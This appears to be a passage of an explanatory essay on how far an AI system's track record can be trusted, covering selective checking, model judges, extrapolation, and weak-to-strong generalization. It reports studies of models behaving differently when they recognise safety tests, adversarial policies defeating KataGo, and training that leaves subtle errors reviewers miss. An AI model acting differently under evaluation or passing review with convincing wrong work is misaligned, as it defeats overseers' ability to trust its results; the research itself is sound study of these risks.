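A useful system can also make its own record look worse. The same researchers trained models on Stanford hospital data to predict the results of three common laboratory tests, and simulated an alert that tells doctors to skip a test when the model predicts its result with high confidence. If doctors comply, the easy cases never get a result, so the model can be judged only on the hard ones. Its AUC then looked up to 20% lower than it was, which could lead a hospital to scrap a model that works. The researchers propose withholding the alert at random for, say, 5% of the cases that would trigger it, and counting each of those results 20 times. This recovered the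 true AUC, although the estimate becomes less precise as the share withheld shrinks.

The same thing could happen to the adviser's record. If employees learned to trust its simple answers and sent the accountants only the puzzling ones, its measured accuracy would fall even though its answers were no worse.

### When checking reverses the pattern

In these examples, selective checking changed how good a system looked, but it can also cause a system to learn the wrong thing. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients with a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Confirming this requires an invasive test called catheterization. In their data from one hospital's emergency department, 2,437 visits led to catheterization within ten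 days, while 65,854 led to neither catheterization nor a stress test.

The researchers trained three models on the catheterized patients to predict who would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. On such patients, the models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. Nobody knew the state of the untested patients' arteries, so the researchers looked at which of them had a major cardiac event within 30 days. For that outcome, the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478. Guessing gives 0.5, so patients who had an event tended to get *lower* scores than those who didn't.

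Their explanation is that some of these conditions barely show on an ECG. A patient whose ECG looks healthy will usually be sent for the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a healthy-looking ECG can therefore be a sign of disease. The settings of one of their simulations, in which 70% of the diseased patients have a form that the ECG can't detect, imply these risks:

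| Patients | Risk with the healthiest-looking ECG | Risk with the most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 75% | 56% |
| Untested | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the first row perfectly would rank patients in the second row in the wrong order. In that simulation, its AUC among untested patients was 0.38. The order reversed only when the disease was partly undetectable and doctors chose whom to test using information the model lacked.

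Weighting by the chance of being tested, as estimated from the ECG alone, didn't help (AUC 0.378). Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on the doctors' other information, raised the AUC to 0.638. The reweighted figure of 87% for the tax adviser has the same weakness as the ECG-only weighting, because it corrects for the difference between routine and unusual questions but not for anything else that influenced the accountants and went unrecorded.

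The hospital results are weaker evidence than the simulation because the outcome changed along with the patients, from needing an artery opened to having a cardiac event. A further experiment shows the effect of changing the outcome. Schubert and colleagues trained models on ECGs from 13,589 Chinese patients who had all had the invasive test. One model learned to detect unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal. Its AUC for cardiac events was already below chance among tested patients, at 0.402, and fell to 0.310 among untested ones. So the move to untested patients doesn't explain all of the reversal.

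Other models in that experiment did carry over to untested patients. They were trained to detect three types of heart attack, and they too learned only from patients whom doctors chose to test. Their AUCs for cardiac events were 0.613 to 0.633 among catheterized patients and 0.680 to 0.709 among untested ones. A model trained on selective labels can therefore still work on untested cases if the condition is visible in the data it receives.

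### Benchmarks contain questions that someone can mark

Benchmarks are selective in a similar way, because their builders need questions whose answers they can mark. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that they had to use only multiple-choice tasks, as much other benchmarking work does, because methods for marking free text precisely are still developing. Yet most everyday use of language models involves free text.

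It isn't obvious whether such selection makes models look better or worse. A question with a well-known answer is more likely to have appeared in a model's training data, which would make the score too high. But test builders also often pick questions that models find difficult, as in MedQA-MM, and then the score may understate how well models do in ordinary use. Some tests go beyond multiple choice by marking written answers against a list of requirements, as the Vals AI tax test does, but they still leave out questions whose requirements experts can't agree on.

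A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. They also found that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test mattered more than knowing it was a test.

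### When another model does the checking

Developers increasingly use language models to mark answers that people have no time to check. This removes the need to choose a small sample, but it adds the checking model's own mistakes to the record. Suppose a model checks all 10,000 of the adviser's answers, and accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. If a share a of the answers is right, the recorded accuracy is

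r = 0.95a + 0.70(1 − a).

If the adviser is 87% accurate, its record will be 91.8%, and if it is only 60% accurate, its record will still be 85%. Its record therefore falls by less than seven percentage points when its accuracy falls by 27.

A model that checks its own answers can accept most of the wrong ones. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session, without seeing the correct answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the share of wrong answers the model accepted was larger than the share of right answers it rejected.

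Using a different model as the checker helps somewhat. Jin and colleagues had six models each judge wrong answers from all six, without telling them which model had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted its own errors were 2.32 to 8.53 times the odds that it accepted other models' errors. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

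Asking a model to solve the problem again without seeing its first answer helped little, because it repeated the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. The researchers did better with a procedure that finds the visible detail that would decide between two rival answers, then has the model look for that detail without knowing either answer. This reduced wrong acceptance to 39.5%, from 58.9% with the best existing method. But the average of two rates, the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was still only 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

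Medical images are probably a hard case. Five of the models accepted wrong answers less often on general questions than on medical ones, by 22 to 34 percentage points. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, which may be better at checking answers.

Choosing a checker from another developer doesn't guarantee that its mistakes are independent. Goel and colleagues measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. A simple version of their measure is

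similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also takes account of whether the models chose the same wrong option, and how confident they were.

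The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions, again without the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so a firm that relied on this judge would have picked the less accurate model.

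Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The questions' difficulty explained little of this trend. These models are now old, and the result is a correlation, but if the trend has continued, a checking model will miss a growing share of errors.

In principle, the accountants can correct for a checker's mistakes. If it accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the true accuracy is

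a = (r − f) / (s − f).

With a record of 91.8%, an s of 95% and an f of 70%, this gives the true 87%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the checker actually accepts 80% of wrong answers, the same record means only about 78% of the adviser's answers are right. To measure f, the accountants need wrong answers they have found themselves. They have 100, all from the 2,000 answers they chose to check because those were quick to look up. If the checker misses more errors on the questions the accountants skipped, the corrected figure will still be too high.

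## Are a capable model's new results interpolation or extrapolation?

Even if the accountants had made no mistakes in marking the answers, their record would not cover partnerships. People often try to settle such cases by asking whether a model is interpolating (answering within the range of its training data) or extrapolating (answering beyond it). Many consider interpolation safe and extrapolation risky.

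A model's training data can cover subjects that its track record doesn't. The adviser may have trained on thousands of pages about partnerships, although nobody has ever checked its answers about them. If interpolation were reliably safe, the partner would have a reason to trust the adviser that didn't depend on its record. Whether she has one depends on what counts as the range of the training data, which researchers define in several ways.

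### The convex hull

With one feature, the idea is simple. For a system that trained on incomes from $20,000 to $150,000, an income of $90,000 is inside the range and one of $300,000 is outside. With more features, the usual definition is geometric. A new point x counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it is a weighted average of the training points:

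x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

With two features, the hull is the area inside an elastic band stretched around all the points. A point can be outside the hull even if each of its features is within the range found in the data. Suppose the youngest people in the data are 22 and earn about $30,000, while the high earners are all over 50. A 22-year-old who earns $140,000 would be outside the hull.

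*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 features, almost every new example is outside the convex hull of the training data. Part of the reason is that an example is outside the hull if it has a higher or lower value on any one feature than every training example. Suppose there are 2,000 training examples, each with 1,000 independent features. On any one feature, a new example has a 2 in 2,001 chance of having the highest or lowest value so far. The chance that this happens on none of the 1,000 features is about 37%, so at least about 63% of new examples are outside the hull, even though they come from the same distribution as the training data. Many of the rest will be outside because they combine ordinary values in an unusual way.

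The paper also cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. A new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion.

New data can fall outside the hull even if real data vary in far fewer ways than they have features, because that variation may be curved. A single number, the angle, describes any point on a circle, yet a new point on the circle is always outside the hull of the others. New inputs can also fall outside the hull in a learned representation, the list of numbers into which a trained network converts an input. Balestriero et al. used a network that turns each photograph into 512 numbers. When they looked at only ten of these numbers, 90% of new ImageNet photographs were inside the hull of a million training photographs. With 20 numbers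 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

By this definition, image classifiers extrapolate on nearly all the test photographs they get right. The adviser's 1,900 correct answers would probably count as extrapolation too, so the label doesn't distinguish them from the partner's question. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". How far a point lies outside the hull may therefore still matter.

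### Support, distance and familiar parts

A less demanding definition counts a case as extrapolation only if it is outside the support of the training distribution, meaning that nothing like it could have turned up in training. An employee's routine question is then interpolation, and the partner's question is extrapolation only if the training data could not have included questions like it.

Other researchers measure the distance from a new case to the nearest training examples, using either expert-chosen features or a learned representation. This gives a scale instead of two categories. But distances in a learned representation depend on which differences the model encodes. If it doesn't encode whether a question involves one firm or two, it will place both kinds of question close together, even if the law treats them differently.

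A case may also combine familiar parts in a new way. The adviser may have seen a great deal about New York, California, partnerships and refundable credits, but never all four in one question. Some people would call answering that question interpolation because every part is familiar, while others would call it extrapolation because the combination is new.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what common networks do outside the support of their training data. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. In a simple network with one input, each unit adds a bend to the otherwise straight graph of the network's output, and the graph stays straight beyond the last bend.

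Suppose a country taxes income at 10% up to $50,000, at 20% from there to $200,000, and at 40% above that. A network that trains on incomes up to $150,000 could learn

tax(x) = 0.10x + 0.10 × max(0, x − 50,000),

which is exactly right for every training example. Its results on three new incomes would be:

| Income | Network's answer | Correct tax |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $180,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |
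| $300,000 | $55,000 | $75,000 |

The second and third incomes are both outside the training range, but the network is wrong only about the third. No one could have learned of this difference from the training data, but someone who knew the tax law could have predicted it immediately.

Xu and colleagues proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In experiments with networks of various sizes, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions just outside the training range. The networks therefore failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond that range. They extended linear functions well if the training examples covered every direction, but the errors were much larger if one feature never varied or some features were never positive. The researchers compare this to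 a photo collection that lacks some combinations of features because camels appear only in deserts.

Networks with other kinds of units extrapolated other functions correctly when the units resembled the function. So a network can extrapolate well if its design suits the subject, whether by chance or because someone who knows the subject chose it. The result isn't a direct guide to how a language model will handle the partner's question, because the question isn't a point on a number line.

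### How drugs bind to proteins

Some of the best measurements of how accuracy changes with distance from the training data come from drug research. A small molecule, or ligand, often works by binding to a pocket, which is a hollow in a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. They used Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 structures released after September 2021, when the models' training data ended.

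The researchers found the most similar training structure for each test structure and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The score reflects both how much of the pocket the two structures share and how much their ligands overlap in position, shape and chemical features. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was less than 2 ångströms out of place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and most of its distances to the protein were right. All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell.

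Škrinjar and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar cases were simply harder by giving the true shape of each protein to a conventional docking program, which places ligands using physics-based rules. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the cases were not harder in that sense. A crude method that copied the ligand's position from the nearest training structure also came quite close to AlphaFold 3 on the most familiar cases. Both results suggest that the models rely heavily on positions memorized from training.

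Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1, so more of the test cases resembled something in its training data. But on cases equally similar to the training data, it seemed to do no better than Boltz-1.

A benchmark can hide this weakness even if every test case is more recent than the training data. About 75% of the ligands in the new structures scored above 50 for similarity, as did 87% of the cases in PoseBusters, an older and widely used benchmark. Suppose a model is right on 80% of cases above 50 and 30% of those below. Its PoseBusters score would be 73.5%, which is of little use to a chemist whose molecule resembles nothing in the training data. Tests also include few such molecules. Polaris' online version of *Runs N' Poses*, the newer benchmark, has 477 structures with a similarity of 80 to 100 but only 76 with a similarity below 20.

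The result also depended on a good measure of distance. Developers often treat two proteins as different if less than 40% of their sequences match, but Škrinjar and colleagues found many such pairs that bind similar ligands in the same position.

Other tests gave partly similar results. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that co-folding models generally beat older docking methods, but even AlphaFold 3 had trouble with new binding positions. In *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking*, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 did worse on ligands that bind away from a protein's main site than on those that bind at it, although the test set was small.

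There is also evidence that accuracy carries over to new ligands. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested models on ligands unlike those in their training data. Three co-folding models put the ligand in the right area in 90 to 92% of 489 cases, compared with 80% for a docking program. But "the right area" is a looser standard than the one in Runs N' Poses, and all the ligands bound to the same enzyme. The results give a chemist good reason to trust the models about roughly where a new ligand binds to that enzyme, but less reason to trust them on an unusual protein.

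### New combinations and new formats

Nobody outside a company knows exactly what its language models trained on, so it is hard to measure how far a new task is from their training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on letter puzzles. The models learned to write out their intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought reasoning. One operation in the puzzles replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moved the first letter to the end.

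Each puzzle applied two operations in a row. The models got every solution exactly right on combinations from the training data. Models trained on three of the four possible combinations got only 0.01% of solutions completely right on the fourth, although both operations had appeared in training. No solutions were completely right when the test included an operation absent from training. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

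The written steps did not reliably show whether the answers were right. Some models were trained on the two operations in one order and then tested on the reverse order. They wrote the wrong steps every time but always got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

The failure was less complete than these figures suggest. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, solutions to the new combination scored 0.69, and those with only unfamiliar operations scored 0.29. Adding a small share of new examples to the training data, about 0.015%, was enough for the models to learn an unfamiliar combination quickly. Training on three combinations of two operations also gives a model very little reason to treat the operations as separate parts, whereas a model trained on much of the web has seen far more combinations. Zhao and colleagues did find similar trends in existing models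 of up to 14 billion parameters, but only after training them further on the same kind of puzzle. They acknowledge that ordinary language may behave differently.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a problem can be new. The models had to work out the shortest time for a job whose steps can overlap. If a cook needs 30 minutes for a salad, 10 for the dressing and 5 to combine them, the answer is 35 minutes, because the first two steps can happen at once. The researchers wrote the same problems as ordinary text, as a graph (a list of which steps lead to which) and as computer code.

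Models trained on small problems got better at larger ones in the same format, with every training method except the simplest. But training on graphs or code gave little or no reliable gain on the same problems in ordinary text, and sometimes made the models worse. A model trained only on graphs tended to add up all the times on problems stated in words, which would give 45 minutes for the salad. A person who had learned the method would probably find a longer recipe harder than a reworded one.

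The graph training helped. A small model that trained first on graphs and then on text scored 78.2% on text, compared with 69.8% for one that spent the same number of training steps on text alone. It seems to have needed practice with text before it could use what it had learned from graphs. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers left out larger ones because those already did reasonably well without extra training. Still, if the accountants checked the adviser only on completed forms, they could easily rewrite some of the old cases as letters and test whether it is as accurate on those.

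### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players, and few machine-learning systems have a longer or better track record.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. More calculation helped KataGo somewhat, but it still lost 72% of the games when it searched 10 million positions per move.

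The program that attacks KataGo is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs, but human experts have learned its method and can use it to beat several superhuman programs. The positions involve only ordinary stones and rules, so in one sense every part is familiar, but the whole arrangement is presumably rare in the games KataGo played against itself.

Training KataGo on positions of this kind has made the attack harder but hasn't stopped it. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo. After KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data, the researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

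KataGo's record is still good evidence that it will beat a strong human who plays normally, but poor evidence about an opponent who chooses positions because KataGo handles them badly. The tax adviser's clients could similarly seek out its errors. Suppose a client wants a deduction that the law doesn't allow, and the adviser wrongly approves it for 5% of wordings. If the errors are independent, a client who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one approval.

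### The unit distance conjecture

KataGo failed in a game it had mastered, but a model can also solve a problem that no person has solved. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, which grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

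The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder describes this as a gain of roughly 1% for each doubling of the number of points. Erdős's conjecture ruled out any such steady gain, even one this small.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof and discusses where its ideas came from. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Replacing these with a richer number system gives a different set of points. The natural approach is to choose one such system and take more and more points from it. Sawin explains that this only reproduces Erdős's bound, so it gives no sign that changing the number system helps. The model instead kept the size limit on its points fixed and let the number system grow.

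This requires infinitely many suitable number systems, which number theorists already knew how to construct. An important counting step also resembles an earlier argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The nine mathematicians describe the growing number system as new to this problem, though others had used growing systems in problems such as packing spheres.

Thomas Bloom and Melanie Matchett Wood differ in emphasis about how original the construction was. Bloom thinks people missed it because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture most experts believed, persist with other number systems and know the relevant theory. Wood believes a group of experts with the right knowledge would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but that nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. A column from the Mathematical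 Association of America (MAA) likewise credits the model mainly with assuming Erdős was wrong and persisting with known approaches.

Arul Shankar, by contrast, thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. He guesses that a fairly short list would have been enough here, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

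*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached the same central structure without internet access. More than one model could therefore reach it, although the researchers chose the problem knowing that AI had already solved it.

The convex hull definition can't settle whether the disproof is interpolation, because there is no agreed way to treat proofs as points and average them. If interpolation means combining familiar parts, the word fits most of the proof, but it then covers both a result that specialists had missed for almost 80 years and the letter puzzles on which small models failed. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used techniques similar to the proof's to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

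### What the labels imply for trust

The partner can't judge from either label how likely the adviser is to be right. Mathematicians accepted the disproof because they had checked it, and they would have had to check it just as carefully if someone had called it interpolation. Wood points out that such a success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. In the earlier test on open Erdős problems, even the best model solved very few.

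Interpolation is therefore a weak reason to trust an answer. Škrinjar and colleagues warn that a small chemical change to a familiar ligand can move it to a new position, while a co-folding model may confidently return the old one. The partner's adviser could make the same kind of mistake by applying the rule for credits from one firm to credits from two. Extrapolation is an equally weak reason to reject an answer, since the correct tax on $180,000 and the wrong tax on $300,000 are both extrapolations.

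It would be more useful to her to know how accuracy changes with distance from the training data. If the vendor recorded how thoroughly the training data covered each of the 2,000 checked questions, the accountants could see whether accuracy falls as coverage gets thinner. Accuracy near 95% even on thinly covered topics would give the partner some reason for confidence, while a drop to 70% would give her a reason to pay a specialist. But the accountants can't do this without the vendor's help, and if her question is further from the training data than any they checked, they would have to extrapolate too.

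## Does success on problems people can check carry over to harder ones they cannot?

The accountants could extend the adviser's record to partnerships by paying a specialist to mark some answers. For some questions, no such specialist exists. A company might ask the adviser to arrange 200 linked firms in 30 countries so that the group pays as little tax as the law allows. People could check parts of the plan, but perhaps nobody could tell whether the parts work together.

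Nobody can directly measure a system's accuracy on questions people cannot check, because nobody has the answers. Researchers instead use questions whose answers they know, withhold those answers during training, and use them only at the end to score the system.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could train a system that is more capable than they are. They let a small language model play the part of the people and a large one the part of the more capable system. The experiment had three steps:

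1. Train the small model (the teacher) on correct answers, then have it answer new questions.
2. Train the large model (the student) on the teacher's answers, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find the best score one could hope for.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best − teacher).

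If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the best copy. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets | Typically about half, but about 25% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
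| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Which chatbot answer people preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

The last row is discouraging, because developers use models that predict people's preferences to train chatbots.

Burns and colleagues suggest that students can beat their teachers because a large model has already learned a lot about the task, and the teacher's answers mainly train it to use what it has learned. If so, the student's success depends largely on what kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If the accountants mislabelled answers at random, their mistakes would have no pattern for a student to learn, but if they were always wrong about credits from two firms, it could learn that mistake as easily as a real rule.

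The students did start to copy their teachers' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping the training at the best moment raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers. They had more practical success with a method that lets a confident student disagree with its teacher. During training, the student's target becomes

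target = (1 − α) × teacher's answer + α × student's own current answer,

where α is between 0 and 1, and the student's answer is rounded to a definite yes or no. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%.

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with smaller open models. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence method did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, which could be chance. EleutherAI points out that someone would still need a more reliable check than ordinary human supervision to verify that a superhuman student had learned the right thing.

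Theoretical work also finds limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces them to the teacher's quality and to training the student too long on the teacher's answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) finds that, under its assumptions, training on a weak teacher's answers leaves an error that no amount of extra data removes.

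In these experiments, the teacher labelled questions of a familiar kind. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, however, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a teacher trained on ordinary photographs label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student ended up less accurate than its teacher. The researchers compare the teacher to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. Accountants who know only wages would be in the same position if they had to label partnership questions.

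Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several teachers. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree and then learns how much weight to give each teacher. This method beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data, but it can't correct a mistake that every teacher makes.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Accountants are usually right about simple questions, so one could also train a system only on those and hope that it does well on hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on school science, college science and mathematics, trivia and arithmetic word problems. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or none:

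gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

Easy examples usually recovered 70 to 100% of the gap, even when the model saw only about ten of them in its prompt. On college questions, the share was 74% with examples from 8th grade and 57% with examples from 3rd grade. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. They also found that easy examples can be the better choice when people mislabel hard ones more often, as in one test where 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

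A high share on this measure doesn't mean that accuracy carries over. A model might get 90% of easy questions right, but on hard questions get 40% right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones. The easy examples would have recovered 90% of the gap, yet the model's accuracy on hard questions would still be 32 points lower than on easy ones. In the experiments, too, accuracy fell as questions got harder, whichever measure of difficulty the researchers used.

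Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried a less direct approach, based on the idea that judging a solution is easier than finding one. They took competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and trained an evaluator on solutions to problems from the three easiest levels. They then used its scores to train a model to solve problems.

The best versions of this model solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model, whose developers had used problems from all five levels. The evaluator's scores helped mostly on easy problems, where they raised accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the two harder levels, accuracy rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or three more problems out of 262.

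The approach worked better in programming. A larger model wrote 16 programs for each task, and an evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose one of them. Using the evaluator's choice instead of a single program per task raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved from 1 to 3 out of 100. An evaluator can be useful on problems harder than those it trained on, at least if one of the attempts is right.

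### Why the results conflict

Kordi and colleagues found much less transfer. They ranked the questions in six datasets by their difficulty for thousands of language models, then split each dataset into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap widened. For example, after training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, the largest model did well on the neighbouring groups, but its results fell quickly from the sixth group onwards. Across a wide gap, a trained model sometimes did worse than before training. Transfer from hard problems to easy ones was also limited. On a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest group made models worse at easy puzzles.

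Kordi and colleagues give two main reasons why earlier studies were more optimistic. First, those studies mostly judged difficulty by what people find hard, so their "hard" questions included many that models find easy. Second, they used only two or three broad levels of difficulty, which hides what happens when the difference in difficulty is large. The second reason seems stronger, because Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on what models find hard and still found that easy examples recovered most of the gap.

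The studies also measured different things. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared a trained model with the same model before training. If training on hard questions hardly helps, training on easy ones can match it and still achieve little. The studies started with different kinds of models too. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model that had only learned to predict text, so a few examples could show it how to answer questions. The models in the later study had already learned to follow instructions, which left less for the examples to bring out.

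Both studies found that transfer weakens when the gap is wide, which suggests moving from easy to hard in small steps. Burns and colleagues tried this with a chain of increasingly large models, each used to train the next. It helped with chess, made little difference on language tasks and did not improve predictions of preferences.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, had more success with addition. They taught a very small model to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the digits in reverse order. The model then answered 17-digit problems, trained on its own answers and moved on to 18 digits. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers gave it no more correct answers.

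Getting from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 steps, so a model that kept 99% of its accuracy at each step would finish with 43% of it. Errors did build up this way in multiplication and mazes until the researchers filtered the model's answers by length and by majority vote. The same method of addition works for numbers of any length, but a tax question about credits from two firms may involve a rule that never comes up with one firm.

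### What the stand-ins leave out

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. One is that future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so a system trained on people's answers could learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could produce a better one. The large models in the experiment had no similar prior training in imitating small ones.

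The large models had also been trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included answers to similar questions. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in such text, so it might be harder to draw out of a model. The researchers ran a small test of this with an image model pretrained without labels. It still did much better than its weak teacher, which is mildly encouraging.

A more basic limitation is that someone has already found the answer to every question in these experiments, so verification bias also affects the questions that stand in for ones people cannot check. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

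### The errors that reviewers miss

This gap in the evidence could be dangerous in alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One leading plan is to have AI agents do more and more of this research, including assessing whether the next model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that such assessments could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

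The paper calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. People can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could define exactly what a bus looks like. The worrying tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example may be deciding how much a laboratory test of a model's honesty reveals about its honesty in real use.

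Training agents to produce work that reviewers approve of tends to remove the mistakes reviewers notice and leave the others. Suppose that out of 1,000 research reports, 90 contain an obvious mistake and 10 a subtle one. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, they miss 18 faulty reports. If training then cuts the obvious mistakes to 9 but doesn't affect the subtle ones, reviewers will miss about 10 of the 19 remaining faulty reports. Fewer faulty reports get through, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 18% to more than half.

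So this effect makes review less informative without necessarily making the research worse. The outcome is worse if training also turns obvious mistakes into subtle ones, which could happen because a convincing wrong report earns the same reward as a right one. If 20 of the 81 obvious mistakes that disappeared had become subtle instead, reviewers would miss about 28 faulty reports. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to worry about this, but they don't estimate how often it would happen.

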